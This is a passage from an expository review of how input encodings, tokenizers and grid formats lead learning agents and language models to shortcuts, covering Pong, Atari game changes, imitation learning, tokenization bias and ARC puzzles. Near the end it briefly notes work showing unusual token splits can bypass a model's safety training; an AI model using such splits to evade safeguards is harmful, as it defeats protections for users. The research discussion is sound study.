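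Encoding matters here because the guarantee assumes that the agent observes the whole level. If two levels produce the same observation but require different actions, no agent can play both perfectly. The guarantee then weakens when this unavoidable regret is larger in the worst mixture of levels than in the mixture the agent eventually faces. An image too small to show the goal, as in some of the RGB mazes, would create this problem.

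The practical methods fall short of the guarantee for other reasons:

- Selection can only favour levels that turn up. When the edits couldn't move the cheese off the dish, both methods failed below some share of distinguishing levels. When the edits could separate the objects, ACCEL found distinguishing levels even if the original mixture contained none.
- Regret requires an estimate of the best achievable reward. An exact calculation made ACCEL robust at every positive share tested. In a harder game with keys and chests, using the highest reward the agent had ever achieved misled ACCEL, which then did worse than ordinary training.
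- The reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels, which designers may not have thought about.

Choosing the levels with the lowest reward is a poor substitute. In a similar maze, about 80% of the levels chosen this way had cheese the agent couldn't reach, so the agent learned almost nothing.

### When extra information makes an imitator worse

The extra dish channels repeated information the agent already had, but new information can also do harm. An observation often includes details, such as a particular background, that don't matter to the task but happen to correlate with success in the training levels. Researchers call an agent's reliance on such details observational overfitting. A related problem, causal confusion, arises in imitation learning.

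Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation, trains a network to predict an expert's action from the expert's observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. Its predictions match the recorded driving well, but the light is an effect of braking, so on the road the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered, the same network would have to learn from the view of the road.

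Suppose the expert brakes during five separate stretches of a 1,000-frame recording. The action changes only ten times, so a network that repeats the previous action is right in about 99% of frames. On the road, however, the previous action is the network's own, so if it starts without braking and always repeats itself, it will never brake.

de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. In the Atari games, they drew a small symbol for the action in a corner of the screen. The comparison networks had the same architecture and learned from the same demonstrations, but received the original screen, or random noise in place of the previous action. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When they controlled the game themselves, those with the extra information needed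 many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed altogether. In Pong, they had a lower prediction error than the comparison networks and still earned less reward.

Nobody has to plant the cue for this to happen. de Haan and colleagues reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, with and without a record of the car's past positions:

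| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Interventions and collisions varied a lot between trials, but every measure of actual driving favoured the network without past positions. Ordinary overfitting wouldn't explain this, because past positions improved predictions on driving the network hadn't trained on. A designer who compared the two encodings by prediction error would choose the one that led to worse driving.

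Removing past observations isn't always an option, since a single frame doesn't show how fast anything is moving. But a network given several past observations can work out the expert's last action and repeat it, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. Its proposed method targets only that cue and learns entirely from recorded demonstrations. The paper also criticises the 2019 experiments for using simplified environments with the misleading cue added by hand, which is fair, although the criticism doesn't apply to the driving results.

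De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that is in effect a search over encodings. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden. If $X$ is the list of $n$ inputs and $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones, with a 0 for each hidden input, the network receives $X \odot G$ (each input multiplied by its 0 or 1) together with $G$. Setting $G$ after training turns the network into any of $2^n$ policies, each relying on a different subset of the inputs.

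The next step is to find the subset the expert used. The recorded demonstrations aren't enough to identify it, because many subsets predict them equally well. One version of the method lets the network act with different subsets, records the reward, and fits a linear model of how much each input raises or lowers it, then favours the subsets that the model scores highly. Another version asks the expert what to do in the situations where policies using different subsets disagree most. De Haan and colleagues report that this version needs orders of magnitude fewer expert answers than DAgger, a standard method that also queries the expert.

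The search assumes that each input stands for one separate thing, which is true of a list of positions and speeds but not of pixels. It also needs either an expert to ask or a safe place to practise. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai et al., 2023) presents a method that needs no expert queries or rewards, but the experimenter must be able to choose the system's starting state. The paper proves, under certain assumptions, that the method never hides an input that influences the expert's actions. The method may leave some misleading inputs in place, and the paper demonstrates it only on two simple control systems.

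An agent that learns from reward is less prone to the copycat problem, because it trains on the consequences of its own actions, and blindly repeating earlier actions earns little reward. But it can still rely on another player's actions, which works almost perfectly in Pong.

### The opponent's paddle

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus its opponent's, so scores range from −21 to 21. Agents that learn from pixels have been reaching the maximum score for years, and the game seemed too simple to have hidden problems.

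In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the shortcut by building agents whose decisions people can read. A concept bottleneck makes an agent base its decisions only on quantities that people can understand. Their agents, called SCoBots, receive a list of objects with properties such as position and size. Fixed formulas then compute relations between the objects, such as distance and speed. A small network learns to choose actions using these numbers, and the researchers convert it into a decision tree.

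The tree for Pong based its decision on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the height of the ball with a slight delay, so the paddle shows roughly where the ball is. Across 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle was 99.6%.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible, though it kept playing. Both SCoBots and ordinary pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play, so the pixel-based agents had depended on the opponent too. Importance maps, a common diagnostic tool that highlights the parts of an image that affect a decision, had not revealed this dependence. They had marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays properly.

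One proposed explanation is that agents rely on the paddle rather than the ball because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes it a less reliable cue. This could apply to the pixel-based agents, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, whose object positions came from the game's memory, not the screen.

Deleting the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem. The retrained agents played well both in the normal game and against the invisible opponent, so an agent doesn't need to see its opponent to win at Pong. Agents given an additional reward for staying level with the ball also stopped relying on the opponent. Deleting an object is simpler than changing the reward, but someone first has to know which object to delete, and here they could find that out by reading the tree.

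Delfosse and colleagues call the problem goal misalignment, but "shortcut" seems a better word for what these tests found. An agent that plays at random when the opponent disappears has lost the cue it used to find the ball. It isn't skilfully pursuing some other goal, unlike the CoinRun agents that ran to the end of the level.

### Masks, planes and lists of objects

SCoBots and pixel-based agents learned the same shortcut, so describing a game in terms of objects isn't enough to prevent it. The way the encoding presents the objects matters as well. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, compared six encodings of the same games, four of them versions of a method called OCCAM, which blanks out everything except the objects:

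- Greyscale pixels are the usual input, a shrunken grey image of the whole screen.
- Object masks keep the pixels inside a box around each object and blank out the rest.
- Binary masks fill every box with 1s, so all that remains is where the objects are and how large their boxes are.
- Class masks fill each box with a shade that shows what kind of object it is.
- Planes give each kind of object its own channel of 0s and 1s, much like the cheese and the dish.
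- A semantic vector lists the objects' positions and other properties as plain numbers, with no image.

They trained agents on normal Pong with three random seeds per encoding. They then tested the agents with the opponent hidden, and with a "lazy" opponent that stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. The lazy opponent makes a good cue-conflict test, since its paddle no longer shows where the ball is going:

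| Encoding | Normal opponent | Lazy opponent | Hidden opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels | 21 | −4.38 | Not reported |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.25 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.25 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.44 | 21 |
| Semantic vector | 21 | −21 | −20.88 |

Agents scored perfectly in training conditions with all six encodings, so those scores could not be used to tell the encodings apart. Agents that used the masks and planes coped without the opponent's paddle, even though these encodings still showed it. The semantic vector contained the ball's exact position, but agents that used it lost nearly every point outside training conditions.

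Blüml and colleagues explain this by combining the effect of masking, which leaves only the objects, with a convolutional network's bias towards relations between things that are close together. The ball is next to the agent's paddle when it matters, while the opponent is on the other side of the screen. In a list of numbers, neither object is nearer than the other. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately. Pong's background is also almost empty, so it isn't obvious why blanking it out should make such a difference to a convolutional network that already had the same bias.

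The amount of detail an encoding removed doesn't explain the ranking either. Object masks keep the most detail of the four OCCAM encodings and did best against the lazy opponent. For binary masks and planes, the confidence intervals ran from just below zero to 20, so some of those agents probably still relied on the paddle. With three seeds, the order among the four encodings is uncertain, but the gap between them and the semantic vector is clear.

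Blanking out the background can also create a shortcut. In *River Raid*, the player flies a jet along a river and must avoid the banks, which the masks remove because they aren't objects. In the normal game, agents with object masks scored 7,939 and pixel-based agents 7,849, so the masks did not seem to hurt performance. When the layout of the river changed, the pixel-based agents fell to 6,689 and those with object masks to 2,904. The other OCCAM encodings did about as badly. Without the banks to steer by, these agents had apparently learned the river's course from experience, which worked only while the river stayed the same.

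### Recoloured games and changed rules

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended these tests to many more games. Their tool, HackAtari, alters an Atari game by overwriting values in its memory while it runs. To create the lazy opponent in Pong, it resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Most of the changes should make a game easier, or at least no harder.

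To check this, they had about 130 people practise one of 15 games and then play a changed version. Average scores rose on 13 games, fell slightly on one and fell clearly on another. The agents did far worse. Against the lazy opponent in Pong, five of six algorithms that learn from pixels went from winning to losing heavily. The score of DQN, the algorithm that made Atari a standard test, fell from 19 to −15.

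The sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. Because it also learned from pixels, the encoding can't fully explain the shortcut. The HackAtari study suggests that IMPALA's way of collecting and using experience made the difference. But IMPALA was also a weaker player to begin with, and the study doesn't isolate any one part of its training.

The same study compared pixels with object-based encodings. The next table shows scores before and after a change for agents trained with PPO, another standard algorithm. The first three rows change only colours, and the others change how the game behaves:

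| Change to the game | Greyscale pixels | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: player turned red | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 |
| *River Raid*: different colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| *Pong*: lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 18 → 12 | 19 → 12 |
| *Freeway*: all cars stopped | 31 → 7 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
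| *Frostbite*: ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |

The pixel-based agents trained for five times as many frames, so the drops in score are more informative than the scores themselves. Recolouring ruined the pixel-based agents' performance, because they see a new colour as a new shade of grey. Agents with object masks that keep those shades lost a little of their score in two games and more than half of it in *Breakout*. Agents with binary masks lost almost nothing.

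A binary mask has the same values whatever colour an object is, so recolouring can't affect the agent's input as long as the object detector still works. The last result therefore shows that an encoding can make a shortcut impossible, but not that the agents learned the game any better.

The object-based encodings helped much less with the changes in behaviour, which are a stricter test. They kept most of their advantage in Pong, though object masks scored 12 against the lazy opponent, compared with 20 in the OCCAM tests. The HackAtari evaluation randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time and the OCCAM tests didn't, which may account for the difference. In *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a road, agents with masks no longer got across once the cars had stopped.

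The HackAtari study treats these failures as evidence that the agents had learned shortcuts. For *Pong*, the decision tree and the tests with a hidden opponent support that. The evidence is weaker for *Freeway*, because the agents never saw a screen of motionless cars in training and may fail there without having relied on any particular wrong cue. People who find this version easier have seen stationary objects all their lives.

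If the *Freeway* agents did learn a shortcut, they probably relied on the regular timing of the traffic. No mask would have hidden that timing, because an agent has to see the cars to avoid them, and any encoding that shows their positions from frame to frame also shows how they usually move. Training with traffic that sometimes slows or stops would make the timing a less reliable cue.

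## How text is split into tokens

For a language model, a program called a tokenizer makes most of the encoding decisions that a game designer makes by hand. It cuts text into tokens and gives each one an ID number. The model uses the ID to look up the token's vector, which is a list of learned numbers. The model receives nothing about a word except its tokens' vectors and their order. Developers finalize the tokenizer before they train the model, and many reuse one from an earlier model.

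### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which started out as a way of compressing data. The algorithm begins with single characters (strictly speaking, bytes). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the designer has chosen. Suppose the sample contains *dog* eight times, *fog* four times and *dogs* three times:

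| Merge | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | Tokens in *dogs* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + g | 15 | d, og, s |
| 2 | d + og | 11 | dog, s |
| 3 | f + og | 4 | dog, s |
| 4 | dog + s | 3 | dogs |

Whether *dogs* ends up as one token or two depends on how often it occurs in the sample and on when the designer stops merging, not on its meaning. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. After all four merges, *dogs* is a single token, but *fogs*, which the sample doesn't contain, is *fog* followed by *s*. The plural ending is therefore a separate token in *fogs* but not in *dogs*.

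### Which strings share a vector

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses the word *dogs* to explain why the way text is split matters. If the word is split into *dog* and *s*, a model can reuse what it has learned about *dog*, but it has to learn how *s* changes the meaning. If the word is one token, its vector has to represent both the animal and the plural.

A simplified model shows how much the two cases differ at the start of training. It represents each word as the sum of its tokens' vectors, which have length 1 and random directions, so different vectors are almost at right angles. The dot product of *dog* is then about 1 with *dog* + *s* and about 0 with the single token *dogs*. For a linear model, this dot product is the neural tangent kernel, so training on sentences about a dog immediately affects the output for *dog* + *s* but barely affects the output for *dogs*.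 Single tokens behave like the one-hot letters in the YY and YZ experiment, and split words behave like the overlapping codes.

Real models can recover much of the missing similarity from data, because *dog* and *dogs* turn up in similar sentences. They also pick up spelling. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that token vectors contain information about the letters in a token, especially in larger models. One proposed reason is that knowing how tokens are spelled helps a model connect related words that have no token in common. For example, the tokenizer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, keeps *dictionary* whole but splits *dictionaries* into *diction* and *aries*. Models need examples to learn these connections, so the split should matter most for rare strings.

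The tokenizer can also influence which internal structures a model develops. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 3 million weights through training and found that it developed a distinct structure for counting spaces and line breaks. They say spaces were important partly because the tokenizer often left them as separate tokens.

### A causal estimate

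The effect of giving a string its own token is hard to measure. Strings in the vocabulary are more common than strings outside it, so a model would probably predict them better even without their own tokens. Training models with and without each string's token would take far too much compute.

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister et al., 2025) avoids this problem by comparing strings just above and just below the vocabulary cutoff. BPE ranks candidate tokens, and the vocabulary size that sets the cutoff is arbitrary. In the example above, a designer who stops after three merges includes *fog* and excludes *dogs*, although the two are almost equally frequent. Strings this close to the cutoff should be alike in everything except whether they have their own token. Economists use the same method, called regression discontinuity, to study people who fall just on either side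 of a threshold.

Lesci and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and continued the BPE algorithm beyond that point to find the strings that would have come next. They measured the average log-probability $Y(v)$ that the model gave to each string $v$ in context, and fitted

$$Y(v) = f(k_v) + \psi W_v$$

to a window of 5,000 strings around the cutoff. Here $k_v$ is the string's rank, $f$ is a straight line, and $W_v$ is 1 if the string has its own token and 0 if it doesn't. If nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff, the jump $\psi$ is the effect of having a token.

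A model with 57 million weights (not counting the token vectors) assigned a log-probability of −7.72 to strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 to strings just outside it. The difference of 2.88 means that a string was more than 17 times as probable under the model if it had its own token. In a model with 850 million weights, the difference was about 1, a factor of 2.7.

A perfect model would show no difference, because the text is the same however the tokenizer splits it, but an untrained model shows a large one. If it gives every token in a vocabulary of size $V$ the same probability, a one-token string has probability $1/V$ and a two-token string $1/V^2$. The gap in log probability is $\ln V$, or about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens. The measured gap fell sharply early in training, as expected, but then slowly grew while the models were still improving. The models with 340 million and 850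 million weights had similar gaps, so making models larger may not remove the effect. All the models were fairly small, and most of the experiments used English text.

This is strong evidence that tokenization affects how readily a model produces a string, even when the text stays the same. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the effect may help explain why language models favour short outputs, and may make them less likely to write in languages whose words the tokenizer cuts into many pieces. The experiment doesn't show that a model relies more on a string in its input as a cue when that string is a single token.

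### Grouping the digits of a number

Numbers show how a split can suit one procedure and get in the way of another. The tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 grouped digits in threes from the left, whereas people who write commas in long numbers group them from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, compared the two groupings on sums such as 8302080 + 3529456:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
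|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 208 0 | 8 302 080 |
| Second number | 352 945 6 | 3 529 456 |
| Answer | 118 315 36 | 11 831 536 |

In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, grouping the digits in threes from the right makes each token of the answer the sum of the two corresponding tokens, plus any carry: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831, and 8 + 3 = 11. With groups from the left, the answer's second token, 315, is 020 + 294 plus a carry of 1. The model has to assemble 020 from the end of 830 and the start of 208, and 294 from the end of 352 and the start of 945. The groups are misaligned because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its groups start one place higher. Grouping from the left also aligns the tokens when the answer and the numbers being added have the same number of digits.

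Singh and Strouse forced the right-hand grouping by adding commas. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas, and extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help. Almost all of the accuracy lost with left-hand grouping came from sums whose answer was longer than both numbers. GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of these right with that grouping. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong. In the sum above, the fourth digit is the 3 in 315, which comes from the last digits of 830 and 352. The number of carries made no clear difference.

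Such a regular error suggests that the model had a procedure that worked only when the groups lined up. That resembles a shortcut, but nobody has identified the procedure. When examples in the prompt showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sum already had commas.

Developers still split numbers in different ways. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models use single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of up to three digits. Trinity Large groups digits from the right, and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason. When Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, regrouping the digits from the right raised its accuracy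 from 36.5% to 70.2%, even without retraining.

Tokenization also affects what the model has to write. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, point out that a model trained to answer 578 as one token must work out all three digits at once, and gets no credit for two correct digits. If the answer is three tokens, it can work them out one at a time. They trained small transformers on three-digit addition, with the digits in reverse order so that carries run from left to right, and varied the split of the input and the answer separately. These are the average accuracies of the five best saved versions of the model in each condition:

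| | Answer as three digits | Answer as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Input as digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Input as whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the differences come from how the answer is split, and that how the input is split hardly matters. Their training curves support this, but the table is less clear, because splitting the input raised accuracy by 14 points when the answer was one token. Their stronger evidence is that, at the equals sign, a linear classifier could read all three digits of the answer from inside models that had to write it as one token, but usually only the first digit from inside models that wrote it digit by digit. This was true for both kinds of input. The experiment couldn't produce the mismatch that Singh and Strouse studied, because all its numbers had three digits.

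A split that is too coarse can prevent useful features from forming. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models learned six-digit addition with one of two tokenizers. When the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, the models' number vectors encoded the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When most six-digit numbers were single tokens, the vectors encoded none of these, probably because each token occurred too rarely. GPT-2's number vectors also reflect the decimal system. A linear classifier can use them to predict a number's remainder after division by 10 almost perfectly, but does no better than chance for division by 3 or 7. Charton's base-10 models had the same strengths and weaknesses.

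Most of this concerns capability. The correct sum is the same under every tokenizer, so a model that gets the fourth digit wrong has made a mistake rather than pursued another goal. A model can also do arithmetic well despite a poor split. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B scored 100% on simple additions and processed the numbers digit by digit internally, even though its tokens can hold several digits. The more practical problem is comparing models that split numbers differently. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, 83 made such comparisons without mentioning the difference.

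### First names

A tokenizer can also give a model cues that should not affect its answer. In American voter records, names typical of White people and of men are more likely than others to be single tokens, because they are more common in the text developers use to build tokenizers. If a model treats two names differently, it may be responding to what it has learned about a demographic group, to the number of tokens in each name, or to both.

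In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) separated the two using multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, in which changing a person's name shouldn't change the answer. They gave a version of BERT, an older language model, millions of questions with different names and wrong answers. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. For example, when the person was called Nichelle, it chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457. They repeated this for 736 words to build a profile for each of 686 names.

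They then took pairs of groups and assigned each name to the group whose average profile was closer to its own. If the model treated the groups alike, about 50% of these assignments would be correct. For Black and White women's names that were all single tokens, every assignment was correct, so token count can't explain that difference. But within a single demographic group, the test also separated names by token count almost perfectly. Some pairs were harder to separate, and the test couldn't distinguish single-token names of Asian men from those of Asian women. Results for two other models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, were similar but weaker.

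The effect of token count may partly be due to frequency, since names the model has seen less often also have more tokens. An and Rudinger found only weak clustering by frequency, which counts against this. The cutoff method of Lesci and colleagues would be a stricter test if enough names lie near the cutoff. The test doesn't show whether the model responds to the number of tokens or to the particular pieces, which bring associations from other words.

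This is evidence about cues, which were hard to remove. An and Rudinger retrained the model on copies of the questions in which names of every group and token count appeared equally often, which made the training set 16 times larger. The differences remained, which suggests they come mainly from the model's original training.

### New pronouns

Some people use pronouns such as *xe*, *xem* and *xir* in place of *he* or *she*. These are rare in ordinary text, so BPE splits most of them. *Xir* becomes *x* and *ir*, while *his* and *her* are single tokens. Sharing a vector doesn't help here, because *x* and *ir* also occur in many unrelated words.

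Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, gave each form of *xe* its own token with a new random vector. They then fine-tuned a model with 70 million weights on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some of the pronouns. In the test, each prompt stated a person's pronouns, and the model had to choose the right one in the next sentence. Before fine-tuning, it chose *xe* forms correctly less than 1% of the time. Afterwards, its accuracy depended on the tokenizer, on how much of the model they trained, and on how many of the pronouns in the data were forms of *xe*:

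| Weights trained | Share of *xe* forms in the data | Original tokens | One token per form |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 14.5% | 37.8% |
| All | 50% | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Token vectors only | 10% | 16.8% | 53.6% |
| Token vectors only | 50% | 18.5% | 58.4% |

The paper's headline figure is a rise from 14.1% to 58.4%, but that comparison changes both the tokenization and which weights were trained. Within each row, only the tokenization differs, and using one token per form always did better. With the original tokens, training on five times as many examples made almost no difference, so splitting forms into several tokens was an obstacle.

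Part of the gain may come from the scoring. The test takes the most probable pronoun as the model's choice, and Lesci and colleagues found that a string becomes more probable when it is a single token. A second test is less affected by this because it compares sentences that contain the same pronoun. It measures how often the model prefers ungrammatical phrases such as "the xe". After fine-tuning all the weights on the 10% data, the rate was 89.5% with the original tokens and 27.0% with the new ones, so the model with the new tokens had apparently begun to treat *xe* as a pronoun.

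The model lacked a grammatical ability, and the new tokens made that ability easier to learn. The result is also relevant to cues, because the right choice depended on the pronouns stated in the prompt, and a model can follow that statement only if it can use the words in it. However, when Ovalle and colleagues trained only the token vectors, accuracy on *he* fell from 96.8% to about 85% with 10% *xe* forms, though nearly all of that drop also occurred with the original tokens.

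### Unfamiliar splits of the same text

If models depended heavily on the exact tokens, a new split of familiar text should confuse them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks by splitting the prompts at random into smaller tokens or into single characters. The models had learned from one standard split of each text, without the random variation that some developers add during training. They kept most of their performance:

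| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some tasks became easier. When code was split into characters, Llama's accuracy at choosing the right description of a program rose from 68.6% to 82.9%. Other tasks had losses much larger than the average. On one set of science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 39.6% when the text was split randomly.

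The robustness appears during instruction tuning, when developers train a model to respond to requests. Before that stage, the models answered oddly split prompts with misspelled nonsense. They still recovered much of the text, since the untuned Llama could repeat an oddly split word correctly 90.8% of the time. But neither version of Llama could reliably distinguish an odd split from a real spelling mistake. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the untuned model imitates the apparent mistakes in the prompt, while the tuned model has learned to reply fluently whatever the prompt looks like.

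Models cope less well with changes to the text itself. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them with typing errors, missing accents and other everyday variations in five languages. Average accuracy fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the tokenizer. Making the model bigger hardly helped, and versions with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion weights lost 26%, 26% and 22%. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer built only from English text. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect it did better because TokenMonster gives a word the same tokens more consistently, for example with and without a space in front. Decorative Unicode letters reduced accuracy by 53% on average, but by only 11% with the XGLM tokenizer, which turns them into plain letters first. Like the binary masks in the Atari games, this makes one kind of variation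 harmless by deleting it, but it also prevents the model from writing decorative letters.

*No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim et al., 2026) ran a wider range of tests on the same 14 models. Average scores differed by 4.5 percentage points, and scores on one benchmark ranged from 36% to 82%. Model size may explain some of this variation, since a larger vocabulary adds vectors and the models had between 1.3 and 2.3 billion weights. None of the tokenizer properties measured, such as how well a tokenizer compresses text, reliably predicted performance across languages and tasks.

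Zheng and colleagues' results show that a trained model can process the same text split in many ways. They changed the encoding only after training, so their results don't rule out that the original split influenced what the model learned. Altıntaş and colleagues cite work that comes closer to the question of goals, in which other researchers showed that unusual token splits can bypass a model's safety training.

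No experiment described here trained models on data that fitted two goals equally well and then checked whether the tokenizer affected which one they learned. The 14 models would be a good starting point. Suppose a customer-service model has to forward certain messages to a manager, and in training all of these are complaints about one product with an unusual name. Some of the tokenizers would keep the name whole and others would split it. Researchers could fine-tune all 14 models on the same data, then test them on complaints about other products and on friendly messages about this one.

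## Grids written as digits, symbols or images

Somebody has to invent a text form for a coloured grid before a tokenizer can process it. The best-known grids of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids measure up to 30×30 cells, and each cell has one of ten colours.

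Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits. In the standard palette, which *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) lists, 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow, 5 grey, 6 pink, 7 orange, 8 light blue and 9 maroon. The assignment is arbitrary, but digits have an order and an arithmetic that colours lack. The digit for red is greater than the digit for blue, the digit for green is odd, and the digits for blue and red add up to the digit for green. These relations give a model cues that a person looking at the coloured grid would not consider.

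Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such cues in the rules that models gave for their answers. They used ConceptARC, an easier collection built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". It has 480 tasks, made from 160 sets of demonstrations with three test grids each. They gave the tasks to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both as digits and as images, and asked for the finished grid and a rule in words. The table shows accuracy on a single attempt at medium reasoning effort, with and without permission to run Python code:

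| | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

In an earlier study, people given the same tasks as images got 73% right on their first attempt. When o3 received the tasks as digits, it scored higher. Judged by accuracy alone, it had the abilities that the puzzles test.

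### Sorting shapes by colour code

In one ConceptARC task, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. A human solver and Claude both described it that way. Gemini sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by putting lower colour codes first, and removed the first two shapes. Its rule fitted all the demonstrations but gave the wrong answer for the test grid.

A simplified version, in which all the shapes have the same size, shows how this can happen:

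| | Shapes from top to bottom | Removed by position | Removed by lowest code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Blue 1, green 3, yellow 4, red 2 | Blue, red | Blue, red |
| Test | Green 3, blue 1, red 2, grey 5 | Green, grey | Blue, red |

If the palette had given yellow the code 1 and blue the code 4, yellow and red would have had the lowest codes in the demonstration. The code rule would then have failed on the demonstration, even though the picture was the same, and a model that checked the rule would have dropped it.

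Such coincidences are common because a puzzle has so few demonstrations. With four shapes and randomly assigned codes, the top and bottom shapes get the two lowest codes one time in six. This happens in both of two unrelated demonstrations one time in 36. But if a solver tries 20 unrelated rules about numbers, each with the same odds, at least one will fit both demonstrations 43% of the time.

Simpler rules fit by chance even more often. In a task about "above and below", o3 had to tell an out-of-place colour from the main one, and did so by looking for the higher code, which the out-of-place colour had in both demonstrations. If codes are random, the out-of-place colour will have the higher code in both demonstrations, or the lower code in both, half the time.

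A coincidence can also hold in the test grid. In another task, the goal is to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude found the rarest values, sorted them and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. Gemini did much the same, and neither model's answer grid showed how it had reached the answer.

### How many correct answers rested on other rules

Beger and colleagues classified the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. These are the rules behind correct answers, with text input and Python for the models and images for the people:

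| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Humans | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Excluding answers whose rules were missing or too unclear to classify raises the human figure to only 9%.

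According to the paper's percentages, o3 produced the correct grid about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% when it stated an unintended one. The figures were 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Some of this gap may exist because harder tasks attract more unintended rules. Even so, a rule that explains the demonstrations perfectly but fails on about half of the test grids behaves like a shortcut.

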